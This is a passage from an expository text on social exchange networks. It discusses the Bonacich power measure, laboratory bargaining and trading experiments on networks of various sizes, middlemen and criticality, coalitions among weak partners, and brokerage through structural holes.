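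In communication, a positive β can be read as the probability that somebody who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. The score with α set to 1 is then the expected number of messages that a person sets off, directly or indirectly. This reading doesn't work for a negative β, because a probability can't be negative. In bargaining, β only expresses how much other people's options count.

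Bonacich illustrates the effect of β with a small hierarchy in which a president has one subordinate, a manager, who has two subordinates. Counting only direct subordinates ranks the manager above the president, a result that an earlier critic had objected to in a related measure. With α set to 1, the manager scores 2 and the president scores 1 + 2β, so the president ranks higher when β exceeds 0.5. If orders rarely get past the manager, a low β is appropriate and the manager may well be more powerful than the president.

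### What the choice of β leaves open

The rules of an exchange suggest the sign of β but not its size. In the 1983 network, E ranks first whatever the size, but the order of D and F changes. D is ahead of F at −0.4, level at −0.5 and behind at −0.55. Each of these orders has some support. D is slightly ahead in the 1983 averages per deal, Cook and her colleagues predicted a tie, and D is last in the estimated earnings per round. Someone who knew which result to expect could choose a permitted value of β to match any of the three.

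The sign of β also cannot always capture how one deal depends on another. Bonacich assigns a positive β to exchanges in which one deal is contingent on others, which includes the director who needs three actors. On a star with three spokes, the hub's score exceeds a spoke's by 2 / (1 − 3β²), so the hub ranks first at every permitted value of β. Yet under inclusion, the hub gets worse terms than its partners. The formula adds up contributions from partners, so it cannot represent a hub that needs all of them and gains nothing if one refuses.

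The measure does better with independent links, if one reads the scores as total earnings. At β = 0, the hub scores 3 and each spoke scores 1, the same ratio as the 36 and 12 points they would earn by splitting each deal evenly.

How much the choice of β matters depends on the shape of the network. In *Choosing the ‘β’ Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, Rodan compared the scores at the two ends of the permitted range. In data on a social circle of women in the American South and on international trade, the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.98, so the supposedly opposite assumptions gave almost the same ranking. In the network around the Medici family in Renaissance Florence, which has fewer links and longer chains, the correlation was 0.686.

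Rodan found the same pattern in computer-generated networks. The choice of β mattered less in denser networks and more in those with more chains or more people with a single link. He explains this with a ring of four people, who all have equal scores. Attaching one extra person to the ring makes that person's partner strong. The partner weakens its two neighbours in the ring, and their weakness strengthens the person opposite. In a dense network, the same influence reaches people by routes of both odd and even length, so its effects partly cancel.

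The laboratory networks are mostly short lines and stars with several people at the ends, the shapes where β matters most. In large real networks with many overlapping links, the ranking may be nearly the same for any β. That agreement doesn't show that the ranking describes bargaining power, because it may simply reflect the number of links each position has.

Researchers can also estimate β from the outcomes. Bonacich suggests that the best-fitting value could describe how integrated a system is. He mentions work with William Roy on American railways around 1900, where the companies at the centre of the overall network of shared directors were not particularly important, because power lay in separate communities of firms. Those results came from a different measure but are consistent with a negative β. An estimated β can be a useful summary of a system, but the same outcomes can't then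 be used to test independently whether β was right. Rodan proposes calculating the scores at both ends of β's range and using a statistical model to estimate how much weight to give each set. This usually loses little information, but in about 37 per cent of his generated networks the two sets of scores explained less than 90 per cent of the variation in the scores at an intermediate β.

Bozzo and Franceschet (2018), in *A theory on power in networks*, propose an equation for negative connections that has no β. A person's power is the sum of the reciprocals of the partners' power:

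x(i) = sum over the partners j of i of 1 / x(j)

A weak partner has a small x and therefore contributes a lot. The paper uses the line of five to illustrate the difference between centrality and power, but its equation has no solution on that line. An F has only one partner, so x(F) = 1 / x(E). The F therefore contributes exactly x(E) to the E, so D would have to contribute nothing, which the equation doesn't allow.

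Their remedy is to add a small number to each person's own entry in the table of links, as if everybody had a little power from outside the network. With 0.1 added, the scores on the line are about 3.45 for E, 0.72 for D and 0.49 for F, so E comes first, as in the experiments. But this number is also a parameter that the analyst has to choose.

The equation also assumes that the connections are negative, which can be hard to establish outside a laboratory. Bozzo and Franceschet apply it to the pipelines that carry natural gas between European countries, arguing that a country can't sell the same gas to two neighbours. That reasoning fits a producer choosing between customers, but a country that buys gas from one neighbour to sell to another has a positive connection between those two links. A single pipeline network can contain both kinds of country.

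## Bargaining experiments on larger networks

The networks described so far in which people bargained had at most seven members, and Cook and colleagues only simulated their larger ones. In such small networks, a person who is left without a deal at one end can affect the terms at the other end within a few rounds. In a network of several dozen people, nobody can survey all the alternatives, and the effect of one person's weak position might fade before it reaches people far away.

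*A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in which 36 people bargained at the same time. The researchers used eight networks and varied how many deals each person could close, which gave 18 set-ups. Participants played each set-up three times, and the researchers randomly reassigned their positions each time. Every link was worth $2. Over the 54 games, the researchers paid participants about $2,500 in total, or roughly $70 per person.

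On each link, participants posted the percentage they wanted and saw what their partner wanted. When the two demands added up to 100, one of the two participants could close the deal by pressing a button. Participants could also see how many links and permitted deals each neighbour had, and the best offer currently available to that neighbour, but nothing further away in the network. Each game ended after 60 seconds, and links without a deal paid nothing.

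On average, people closed 92.1 per cent of the possible deals. A simple computer procedure that kept closing available deals at random did equally well. People were better than the procedure at choosing partners, but in 36 of the 54 games at least one linked pair could still have made a deal when time ran out. Presumably these pairs could not agree on the terms. They account for more than half of the lost money.

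### Links, deal limits and distant alternatives

Each person could close only one deal. One of the networks contained two groups of three people whose immediate surroundings were identical, with six links each to partners who had seven. But one group's partners were also linked to people with only one link, while the other group's partners were otherwise linked to well-connected people.

People whose partners had access to those one-link contacts averaged 35 per cent of the money in their deals, and the other group averaged 57 per cent. The first group's partners, like D's in the 1983 network, could get good terms from someone who had no other partner. The display probably helped this effect to spread, because participants could see that a partner had a good offer but not who had made it. The comparison uses at most nine deals per group, so the direction of the gap (p = 0.027) is more reliable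 than its size.

People with more links still generally got a larger share per deal. In the three irregular networks, where a few people had many links and most had few, the correlation between a person's number of links and share per deal was 0.59 when everybody could close one deal, so links explained only about a third of the variation in shares. The correlation between a person's share and the average number of links their partners had was −0.60.

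Those three networks had the same list of degrees and differed only in who was linked to whom. The average deal was split about 62 to 38 in the network where well-connected people were linked mainly to each other, and about 68 to 32 in the other two. A person with few links did better if at least one partner also had few links.

People who were allowed more deals got worse terms. To isolate this effect, Chakraborty and colleagues used a six-by-six grid with edges that wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. In one version, rows of people who could close only one deal alternated with rows of people who could close up to three. In deals between the two groups, those limited to one deal took 57 per cent. They needed to agree with only one of their four neighbours, whereas the others needed three to reach their limit.

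In a checkerboard version, the people limited to one deal had only neighbours who could close three, and their share rose to 68 per cent. The 18 people with a limit of three could close up to 54 deals in total, but their neighbours could close only 18.

People who got a larger share of each deal did not always earn more in total. In the version with rows, everyone could in principle make as many deals as their limit allowed. Someone who made three deals at the observed average of 48 per cent would earn $2.88, while someone who made one deal at 57 per cent would earn $1.14.

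The researchers used three more networks to test whether people responded to a shortage they could not see. Everyone had four links, but each member of one group could close two deals, and each member of the other could close three. The researchers varied how many deals each group would still want with the other after its members had made as many deals as possible among themselves.

| Deals wanted by the two-deal group | Deals wanted by the three-deal group | Share taken by the two-deal group |
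|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39 | 57% |
| 24 | 24 | 55% |
| 20 | 14 | 52% |

The terms moved in the direction supply and demand would suggest, but not far. The two-deal group kept a small advantage even when it wanted more deals than the other group could offer. A one-minute game may be too short for people to discover a shortage beyond their own neighbours.

### How well the models did

Of the 1,271 deals, 423 were even splits, and the average split was about 60 to 40. In an earlier session without deal limits, 82 per cent of deals were even, which is consistent with the prediction for independent links.

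Equal dependence predicts much more extreme terms. In the irregular networks with one deal per person, it implied at least 30 deals in which somebody with two captive partners would get nearly everything. Somebody got 98 per cent or more in only six deals, and more than 90 per cent in only ten. The theory also made no stable prediction for the network with the two matched groups.

This result does not show that strong power disappears in large networks. On the line of three, terms had many rounds to drift to the extreme, but here each game lasted a minute, and then everybody moved to a new position. A fairer test would keep 36 people in the same positions for several dozen rounds.

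Braun and Gautschi's 2006 model is simpler. It gives each person a bargaining power b that rises with the person's own number of links and falls with the number of links their partners have. Two people then divide their deal in proportion:

share of i = b(i) / [b(i) + b(j)]

Chakraborty and colleagues considered the model inadequate for predicting their results, mainly because it doesn't account for deal limits, so they tested only its general idea. The correlations of 0.59 and −0.60 support that idea.

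They also objected that b(i) leaves out the partners' other partners, who clearly mattered in the network with the matched groups. The objection seems too strong, because the split also depends on b(j). If j's other partners have few links, b(j) is high and i gets less, which is what happened.

The model cannot distinguish the middle person from a neighbour on a line of seven or nine people, so it predicts an even split between them. On both lines, the middle person and both neighbours have two links each, and so do all their partners. The path index favours the middle person on the line of seven and the neighbour on the line of nine, so an experiment with these two lines could distinguish between the theories.

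### Position and personal style

Participants changed positions at random over 54 games, so each held a fairly similar mix of good and bad positions. Lasting differences between people are therefore unlikely to come from their positions.

Across the 36 participants, people who took longer on average to close a deal also tended to obtain a larger average share (correlation 0.67). Patience may have earned them more, but people who demand more will also wait longer for somebody to agree. The average share also leaves out deals that never happened, so it does not reflect the loss when somebody held out for 60 per cent and ran out of time.

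People also seem to have been less stubborn when they were unsure of a partner's costs. In part of the earlier session, participants paid a private cost for each deal. In some of those games the researchers secretly set every cost to zero, so the only difference from games without costs was that participants couldn't be sure what their partners were paying. People closed between 93 and 97 per cent of possible deals in these games, compared with 72 to 85 per cent when everyone knew there were no costs. Participants may find a low offer easier to excuse when they don't know a partner's costs. But the games with hidden costs came later in the session, so practice could explain part of the difference.

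### Cutting a large network into parts

Most exchange theories cannot make predictions for a network of 36 people. Neuhofer and colleagues put the practical limit at 12, because the methods have to work through the possible combinations of deals. Borch and Girard illustrate the problem with an example of 20 people. A method whose steps increase with the square of the number of people needs 400 steps, while one whose steps double with each added person needs more than a million.

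One solution is to drop links that nobody will use and analyse the pieces separately, as the 1988 theory did with Sheldon's network. *How to Analyze Exchange Networks* (2009) proposed cutting networks in this way so that any of the existing theories could handle the parts. Willer, van Assen and Emanuelson (2012), in *Analyzing large scale exchange networks*, developed a method that distinguishes three things:

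- A break is a link that people never use.
- A domain is a part of the network that works the same way inside the network as it would alone.
- A component is a part that works differently inside the network.

Suppose A is linked to a1, a2 and a3, and B is linked to b1, b2 and b3. A and B are also linked to each other. Each deal is worth 24 points, and everybody can make one deal per round.

A and B each have three partners who can trade with nobody else, so each can get nearly 24 points from one of them. If A and B traded with each other, they would have to split 24 points and at least one would get 12 or less, so they have no reason to trade. The link between them is a break, and the two stars it separates are domains.

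Analyzing a single star saves more work in larger networks. Ten such stars joined hub to hub in a chain contain 40 people, but one four-person star is enough to predict everyone's terms. A hub near the middle of the chain lies on many more shortest paths than a hub at the end, but it gets no better terms because its partners are in the same position as the other hubs' partners.

Neuhofer and colleagues report that experiments and a simulation supported the distinction between domains, components and breaks. They add that the method seems to work only in low-density networks, where few of the possible links exist.

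### What density does to a hub

The eight-person example suggests why. The hubs' partners now form links with each other, one pair at a time, while A and B keep their four links.

| Links added | Density | Hub's predicted terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | Nearly 24 points from any of three partners |
| a1–b1 | 29% | Nearly 24 points from either of two partners |
| a1–b1, a2–b2 | 32% | 18 points from the one partner left |
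| a1–b1, a2–b2, a3–b3 | 36% | Even splits |

(The last two rows use equal dependence and assume that people in equivalent positions get the same terms.)

After the first link, a1 and b1 can split 12–12 and ignore the hubs. But a2 and a3 still compete for a deal with A, so A's terms hardly change. The network now has three domains: one pair and two smaller stars.

The second link hurts A more, because it leaves only a3 without an alternative. A can no longer play two such partners off against each other, but it can still threaten to offer a1 or a2 the 12 points they get elsewhere. This puts A in the same position as the hub of the stem, with a predicted 18 points from a3. Treating A and a3 as a separate pair would wrongly predict 12 each, because the terms of this component depend on links that A may hardly ever use. People in A's position would probably get well under 18, as hubs did in the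 stem.

With all three links in place, everybody has at least two partners who would accept an even split. No link is clearly useless, so none can be cut. Dense networks probably pose this difficulty in general, because when people have more alternatives, fewer links can be ruled out in advance and each deal depends more on the rest of the network.

According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Willer and his co-authors also found that power decreases as density increases. In the example, A keeps all its links but loses its advantage because its partners gain alternatives. A hub in a dense network is therefore likely to have less power than one with the same number of links in a sparse network. This is consistent with Van Assen's classification, in which strong power is rare.

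Density is an average, however, and does not show where the links are. A star of five people and a line of five both have four of the ten possible links, but the person in the middle is strong in the star and weak on the line. Comparing density between networks of different sizes is even less informative. The 36-person grid has a density of 11 per cent although everybody has four possible partners, while the line of five has a density of 40 per cent although nobody has more than two.

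## Middlemen on many routes and middlemen on every route

In the experiments with 36 people, nothing travelled beyond the two neighbours who made a deal. Betweenness is more likely to matter when goods pass from a seller to a buyer through middlemen, because each middleman can charge for letting the goods through. In that kind of trade, a middleman's links to supplier and customer are positively connected.

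Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2017), in *Trading in Networks*, proposed a model of this kind of trade and tested it in the laboratory. A buyer and a seller have no direct link, and a trade between them is worth a fixed sum, say 100 tokens. All the middlemen name their prices at the same time, and the goods take the route whose prices add up to the least. If that total is 100 tokens or less, each middleman on the route receives its price, and the buyer and seller keep the rest. If the total is more than 100, the trade fails and nobody earns anything.

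### Betweenness and criticality

A critical middleman lies on every path between a buyer and a seller. Betweenness counts only the shortest paths, so a middleman can score highly on it and still be avoidable. Suppose goods can go through X alone, or through Y and then Z. X is on the only shortest path, so it has the highest possible betweenness for this buyer and seller, but they can still trade through Y and Z.

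On a ring, two people who aren't neighbours have exactly two routes between them, one in each direction. A ring therefore has no critical middlemen, however large it is.

A ring with hubs and spokes is different. Suppose that four hubs, A, B, C and D, form a ring in that order, and that each has one outer trader (a, b, c and d) who is linked to nobody else. If a sells to c, the goods must pass through A and C but can go through either B or D in between, so A and C are critical for this trade, while B and D compete. If b sells to d, B and D are critical instead. All four hubs have the same betweenness, 8, because their positions are equivalent. Betweenness added up over the whole network therefore doesn't show which hubs a particular buyer and seller need and which they can avoid.

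### Prices with and without a second route

If X is the only middleman, it can charge all 100 tokens. If a second middleman, Y, has its own route, Y can take the trade by charging 99, X can respond by charging 98, and so on until neither charges anything. One competitor is therefore enough to eliminate X's income, even though X has the same links as before.

Competition is less certain if the second route needs two middlemen, Y and Z. Suppose X, Y and Z each charge 100. The goods go through X, because the other route costs 200. If Y cut its price to zero, the route would still cost 100 and Y would earn nothing. The same is true of Z, so neither can profitably compete with X unless the other cuts its price too.

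Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. The table shows the equilibria for several small networks.

| Routes from seller to buyer | Total the middlemen take in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| X | 100 |
| X and then Y | 100, divided in any way, or no trade |
| X, or Y | 0 |
| X, or Y and then Z | 0 or 100 |
| V and then W, or Y and then Z | 0, 100 or no trade |

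Total charges between 0 and 100 aren't stable in these networks. If one route is cheaper, a middleman on it can charge a little more without losing the trade. If the routes cost the same, a middleman can get the trade for certain by charging slightly less.

A critical middleman isn't guaranteed a large share either. In the trade from a to c, B and D compete their prices down to zero, and A and C can divide the 100 tokens in any way, such as equally or 90 to 10. If each side of the ring had two middlemen between A and C, the critical middlemen could even earn less than the other two who handled the goods. In one such equilibrium, A and C charge 10 each, the two middlemen on one side charge 40 each, and the two on the other side charge 100 each.

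### How participants chose among the equilibria

Choi and colleagues ran the game on rings and on a ring with hubs and spokes. *Trading in Complex Networks* (Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2019), a later study that Goyal co-wrote, reports that these networks had up to ten participants. It also reports that middlemen took most of the value of a trade when the network had a critical middleman, but not otherwise. Trade succeeded in nearly 100 per cent of rounds in both cases.

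Participants thus avoided two kinds of equilibrium that the theory allows. Middlemen on two competing routes didn't keep prices high on both, and when several middlemen had to share a route, they seldom asked for more together than the trade was worth. Economists call the second problem double marginalisation, in which each seller in a chain adds a margin without considering how it affects the others' sales.

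A likely reason is that high-price equilibria on competing routes depend on some people accepting zero earnings. If X charges 100, Y and Z earn nothing in every round, so they risk nothing by trying lower prices. Once both have cut their prices enough, X has to respond. Critical middlemen don't face this pressure, because nobody else can take over the trade. They only have to avoid asking for so much that the trade fails.

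Choi and colleagues concluded that prices, successful trades and the division of the gains depended mainly on criticality. The central position did much better than in the 1983 network because a buyer who can deal through only one hub has no alternative.

### Larger networks without a critical middleman

If only critical middlemen can charge much, prices should be low in any network that has none. Cardoso and colleagues tested this with 144 volunteers in Madrid and Zaragoza, using three networks without a critical middleman. Two had 26 positions and an average of three links per position. One of these was random, and the other was a small-world network, in which most links join near neighbours and a few are shortcuts to distant parts. The third network was random, with 50 positions and an average of four links per position.

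The buyer and seller occupied two positions in each network but made no decisions, so a session on a 26-position network had 24 participants. The participants played four series of 15 rounds, with new positions in each series. They could see the whole network and, from the second round of each series, what everyone had charged and earned in the previous round. Each trade was worth 100 tokens.

| Network | Rounds with a trade | Average cost of the cheapest route | Average price on that route |
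|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 26 positions | 97% | 28.3 | 5.5 |
| Small-world, 26 positions | 68% | 76.5 | 13.2 |
| Random, 50 positions | 100% | 5.7 | 1.2 |

The small-world result contradicts the rule that middlemen earn little unless one of them is on every route. The average cost of 76.5 tokens includes failed rounds, in which even the cheapest route cost more than 100 tokens. The reported profits imply that middlemen together took about 57 tokens in a completed trade, more than half of its value, even though the buyer and seller could avoid any one of them.

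Nobody had to charge much for this to happen. The cheapest route usually passed through about six middlemen, and six prices of 13 tokens add up to 78. Each middleman could reasonably have thought their own price was modest.

The evidence for the comparison between the two 26-position networks is limited. Cardoso and colleagues used one network of each type, with two sessions on each, and rounds within a series aren't independent. Participants in one of the small-world sessions were also much younger than in the others, with an average age of 23, and only a fifth were women. The gap in cost is large enough that the shape of the network probably mattered, but another pair of networks could give a larger or smaller difference.

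### What betweenness added

Cardoso and colleagues first tried to extend criticality to middlemen who are on many routes but not all. For each middleman, they calculated the share of all paths between the buyer and seller that passed through that person, which would be 1 for a critical middleman. This share had no clear relationship with the prices middlemen charged, what they earned, or how often they were on the cheapest route.

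They then counted only the shortest paths, which gives a middleman's betweenness for that particular buyer and seller. Middlemen with higher betweenness didn't charge higher prices, but they earned more because they were more often on the cheapest route.

This makes sense because a path counts in the first measure even if it winds through most of the network. A route with 15 middlemen is hardly an alternative to one with five, since everyone on it would have to charge very little. Counting all paths equally raises people's scores for being on many routes the goods will never take.

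Betweenness brought middlemen more trades, but not better terms in each one. The hub with independent links had the same kind of advantage. A critical middleman can get better terms because it can raise its price without losing the trade to somebody else.

### How many separate routes make prices fall

Participants tended to raise their price if they had been on the cheapest route in the previous round and to lower it otherwise. Cardoso and colleagues simulated this behavior. In the simulation, middlemen on the cheapest route raised their price by 2.6 tokens and the others lowered theirs by 1.2, which were the average changes in the experiment.

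These two numbers give a rough estimate of how much competition is needed. Suppose that the buyer and seller have M routes of equal length, with no middleman on more than one of them, and that each route is the cheapest equally often. A middleman then raises its price in one round out of M and lowers it in the others, so the average change per round is

(1/M) × 2.6 − ((M − 1)/M) × 1.2.

Prices rise by 0.7 tokens per round with two routes and by only about 0.07 with three, and they fall by 0.25 with four. In Cardoso and colleagues' longer simulations, which did not cap the cost of a trade, final costs fell to nearly zero when there were more than three separate routes. Among networks with the same number of separate routes, costs were higher in those with longer average paths.

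This may help explain the low prices in the 50-position network. The number of separate routes between a buyer and a seller can't exceed the number of links either of them has, and people in that network had more links on average. But the network was also larger, so the experiment doesn't show that the additional links caused the low prices.

The rule doesn't seem to apply to small rings. Under the rule, prices on a ring should climb until the middlemen take most of the value, because a ring has two separate routes. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, however, middlemen took most of the value only when there was a critical middleman. Perhaps people cut their prices more sharply when they have just one rival route to beat. On a large network, a middleman who has been left out may be unable to work out which price cut would bring the goods back.

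### An earlier experiment with competing traders

Gale and Kariv (2007), in *Trading in Networks*, had already studied middlemen who bought and resold an asset. They arranged the traders in rows. A computer sold the asset to a trader in the top row, who could resell it to any trader in the next row, and so on until a trader in the bottom row sold it to a second computer for up to 100 tokens. Each row had two or three traders, so no trader was critical.

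Every trader named a buying price and a selling price. The asset went to the highest bidder in the next row if the bid at least matched the seller's asking price. Students at New York University played 30 periods, staying in the same row but changing places within it.

In this experiment, high prices are a sign that middlemen are weak. Traders who expect to resell the asset for 100 tokens outbid each other until they pay nearly 100 for it, which leaves them almost no profit. For the version where buyers paid exactly what they bid, the table shows the middlemen's combined profit in a completed trade, calculated as 100 tokens minus the average winning bid in the top row.

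| Periods | Two rows of three traders | Three rows of two traders |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10.0 | 60.0 |
| 11–20 | 1.7 | 39.6 |
| 21–30 | 0.6 | 29.5 |

With two rows of three traders, competition soon removed nearly all the middlemen's profit, but with three rows of two, they still kept almost 30 tokens at the end. In theory, two traders in each row are enough to eliminate profits, but people need time to learn that others will pay a high price for the asset, and each additional row makes this harder to learn.

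The published article *Trading in Networks* (Gale and Kariv 2009) likewise reports that prices moved to the competitive level, at a speed that depended on the network, the pricing rule and the payoffs.

The risk of losing money slowed competition further. In most versions, the payment rules protected participants from substantial losses if they bought the asset and couldn't resell it. When Gale and Kariv made them bear more of the loss, bids in the top row of the network with three rows of two averaged 51.3 tokens in the last ten periods, compared with 91.7 in the otherwise identical version. Choi and colleagues' middlemen never owned the goods, so they couldn't get stuck with them. In markets where middlemen have to buy before they can sell, a second route may therefore reduce their profits less than the posted-price experiments suggest.

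One version had two rows of two traders with one link missing, so that one of the top traders could sell to only one of the bottom traders. Gale and Kariv expected this sole customer, which had a stronger position than its neighbour, to bid less. But in the last ten periods it bid 80.6 tokens on average, not much below its neighbour's 84.5, and they found no clear difference in pricing between traders in the same row. Prices were lower throughout the network than with all the links in place.

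The middleman who was one seller's only customer had to make the same bid to both possible sellers. A low bid would have exploited that seller, but the middleman would have risked losing the asset to the neighbour whenever the other seller had it. Being critical for one supplier is worth less if a middleman can't treat that supplier differently from the others.

### Would haggling change the result?

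Posted prices favour a critical middleman because the buyer and seller can't bargain. If the middleman asks for 99 of the 100 tokens, the trade goes ahead and the buyer and seller divide the remaining token. Real buyers and sellers might refuse, and then the middleman would also earn nothing.

Suppose instead that all three bargain, and that people whom nobody can replace share equally, as in the coat example. One buyer, one seller and one critical middleman would then get about 33 tokens each. If a second middleman could do the same job, both middlemen would get nothing and the buyer and seller would get 50 each. Haggling would reduce the reward for being critical from 100 tokens to 33, but a critical middleman would still do much better than a replaceable one. A critical middleman could still get nearly everything if several buyers and several sellers competed to trade through them.

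Gale and Kariv's experiment offers some evidence that the pricing rule affects who earns what. In their standard version, buyers paid the average of the bid and the asking price. The computer at the top always set an asking price of zero, so the first trader paid at most 50 tokens for an asset that soon resold for nearly 100. That trader kept about half the value despite having two competitors in the same row. When buyers paid their full bid, this profit almost disappeared in the network with two rows of three traders.

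Haggling might also allow some trades that fail under posted prices. The averages from the small-world network imply that the cheapest route cost about 118 tokens in the failed rounds. If six middlemen could have negotiated, each would have needed to give up only about three tokens to complete the trade. But they had to set their prices separately and couldn't revise them within the round. Some trades would probably still fail with haggling, because negotiation takes time and a middleman who expects the others to lower their prices may refuse to do so.

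All these experiments also fixed the links in advance, so a buyer who faced a high price couldn't look for another route. In *Large Scale Experiments on Networks*, Moisan, Choi and Goyal let groups of 8 to 100 people form their own links, including in trading networks where dominant middlemen could emerge. The participants created networks with few links. Some of these networks were centralised and unequal, while others were dispersed and equal.

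## Coalitions, new links and favours that weaken a strong position

Most of the experiments so far fixed the links between participants and had each participant bargain alone. Outside the laboratory, people who get poor terms can look for other partners or join forces with others in equally weak positions.

Emerson expected people in weak positions to try to close the power gap. In his example, the weaker child could lose interest in playing, find new friends, flatter the stronger child or join forces with the stronger child's other playmate. He argued that these are the only four kinds of remedy, because the gap can close only if the weaker side values the other less or gains alternatives, or if the stronger side values the other more or loses alternatives.

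He distinguished these from cost reduction, which makes it easier for the weaker side to meet the stronger side's demands but leaves it just as dependent. One of his examples was greater plant efficiency. A supplier that cuts its costs can accept a big customer's low prices, but if it has no other customer, that customer can ask for even lower ones.

### Partners who bargain as one

A coalition takes away A's alternatives without changing any links. Karen Cook and Mary Gillmore studied this in 1984 in a network of three people. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Cook and Gillmore made one person stronger than the other two by giving the deals different values, and they let the weak pair unite. Weak pairs formed coalitions, and were more likely to do so when the imbalance was more severe. When they united, the coalition and the strong person made almost equal profits.

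According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, people in weak positions can gain power by bargaining as a single unit, but earlier experiments prevented them from doing so.

Suppose A can make one 24-point deal per round, with either B or C, who have no other partners. (The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment.) If B and C compete, A might end up with 22 points. But if they agree not to deal with A separately and to share whatever they get, A can no longer play one off against the other, even though it still has two links. Both sides get nothing if talks fail, so at a 12–12 split each would lose the same amount.

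If A and the coalition of B and C split the points equally, A gets 12 and B and C get 6 each. The coalition removes A's bargaining advantage, but A still earns twice as much as B or C because they have to share their half.

The example also suggests why coalitions formed more often when the imbalance was severe. If A was taking 22 points, a coalition raises B and C's combined total from 2 to 12. If A was taking only 14, it raises their total from 10 to 12, which may not be worth the trouble of organising.

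A coalition has to include everyone who could replace its members in a deal with the strong person. If A had a third partner, D, who stayed outside, A could turn to D whenever B and C asked for too much. But the coalition doesn't need every weak person in the network. In the 1983 network, the E on the left has only two good partners, the neighbouring F and the person in the middle, so a pact between those two would end the competition for that E. However, they had no link to each other and no map of the network.

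### What breaks a coalition

A needs to win over only one member. In a coalition of two, each member gets 6 points, so either would gain by secretly accepting 7 from A, who would keep 17. Larger coalitions are easier to break because each member has a smaller share to lose:

| Members of the coalition | Each member's share | Most that A can keep by luring one away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Just under 18 |
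| 3 | 4 | Just under 20 |
| 6 | 2 | Just under 22 |

The prospect of future rounds can hold a coalition together if betrayal means a return to open competition. Suppose that competition gives the weak people a combined 2 points per round, and that A offers one member the full 12 points to break the coalition. In a coalition of two, that member gains 6 points once and then loses 5 in each later round, so the offer is worth taking only if at most one more round remains. In a coalition of six, the member gains 10 points and then loses less than 2 per round, so the loss takes six more rounds to equal the gain.

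These calculations assume that the other members notice the betrayal and stop cooperating. If A can make deals in secret, a member may hope to take the better offer and still keep the benefits of the coalition. People who expect to change positions soon also have little to lose by defecting, so an experiment that rotates positions every few rounds is a poor setting for coalitions.

Members also need a way to share the proceeds, since only one of them closes the deal. They could pay each other or take turns. Whitmeyer suggested that the people at the two ends of a line of three take turns sitting out. This would amount to a coalition without a contract, but participants apparently didn't manage it by themselves. Cook and Gillmore showed that people will unite when the rules offer them the chance, but this is weaker evidence that they can organise and maintain a coalition without such help.

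### New links and the position of a broker

Adding a link can help people who had no part in making it. If two spokes of a three-spoke star become partners, the network becomes the stem, and the third spoke, who can still trade only with the centre, can expect to keep almost 10 of 24 points instead of almost nothing. If links take effort to build, each spoke has a reason to wait for the others to build one.

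Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt asked what happens when everybody tries to become a broker. In *Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (2008), they built on the work of the sociologist Ronald Burt, who used the term "structural hole" for a gap between people who aren't linked. Somebody with links to both sides of the gap can profit from it. Burt measured how far a person lacks such opportunities with an index called constraint:

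constraint of i = sum over the contacts j of i of [p(i,j) + sum over others q of p(i,q) × p(q,j)]²

In the simplest case, p(i,j) is 1 divided by the number of i's contacts if i and j are linked, and 0 otherwise. The second term becomes positive when i's contacts are linked to each other. If none of them are and i has n contacts, i's constraint is 1/n, and lower values are better for a broker.

For six people, the formula gives these values:

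| Network | Person | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Hub | 0.20 |
| Star | Each spoke | 1.00 |
| Star with one link between spokes | Hub | 0.30 |
| Star with one link between spokes | Each of the two linked spokes | 0.92 |
| Two groups of three, all links between groups | Everybody | 0.33 |

In the star network, any two spokes can improve their positions by linking to each other. This closes one of the hub's structural holes, and the hub can't prevent it.

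Buskens and van de Rijt found that the most common stable networks divide people into two groups of roughly equal size. Each person is linked to everyone in the other group and no one in their own. This spreads the benefits of brokerage evenly, so nobody can keep an advantage in the long run.

Equal group sizes matter. If the groups had two and four members, each member of the smaller group would have a constraint of 0.25 and each member of the larger group would have 0.50. One member of the larger group could then drop both existing links and link to the other three instead. This would lower the constraint on all four from 0.50 to 0.33, so they would all agree to the change.

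Constraint measures opportunities for brokerage and doesn't directly predict terms of exchange, but the same move would also affect bargaining. With one deal per round, two people facing four would always find partners and leave two of the four without a deal. With three people on each side, everyone can have a deal, so there is no reason to expect uneven splits.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, any two people connected by a path can create a surplus. They split it equally if they have a direct link, but people who deal through intermediaries give them a share. People therefore form links to create surplus, to earn a share of other people's deals, and to bypass intermediaries in their own. The main result is a star in which one person is the intermediary for all deals between the others.

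A lasting star network is easier to understand if links are costly. Suppose six people can all deal with each other, and each deal is worth 24 points. A middleman whom nobody can avoid takes a third, and other middlemen earn nothing. Each link costs both of its members 5 points per round.

| Network | Hub's earnings per round | Everyone else's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 115 | 39 |
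| Ring | – | 50 |

On the star, two spokes who deal through the hub get 8 points each. A link of their own would give them 12 each, but the 4-point gain is less than the link's cost of 5, so no pair wants to bypass the hub. All five spokes would be better off in a ring, which has no critical middleman. They could form one by linking up in a line, with the three people in the middle dropping their links to the hub. Each spoke would go from 39 points to 50, but only if enough of them acted together. The hub keeps its position because the spokes can't coordinate, and the same difficulty protects a strong person from a coalition.

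If a link cost less than 4 points, pairs of spokes would start bypassing the hub on their own. Burt's measure does not include a separate cost for links, which may be one reason the two models differ. When Moisan, Choi and Goyal let groups form their own links, only some of the networks became centralised. A broker's advantage therefore probably depends on how much a bypass costs and whether the people who need it can share that cost.

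### Favours without negotiation

Colleagues and neighbours often help each other without bargaining, and without knowing whether, when or how the other person will return the favour. Exchange theorists call this reciprocal exchange. In negotiated exchange, by contrast, both sides know and agree on their benefits in advance, according to a Grantome summary of Linda Molm's research project.

Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999), in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, compared the two forms of exchange in a laboratory experiment. They expected people to use power less in reciprocal exchange. Neuhofer and colleagues report that average power use was lower, although Molm and colleagues found only partial support for their more specific predictions.

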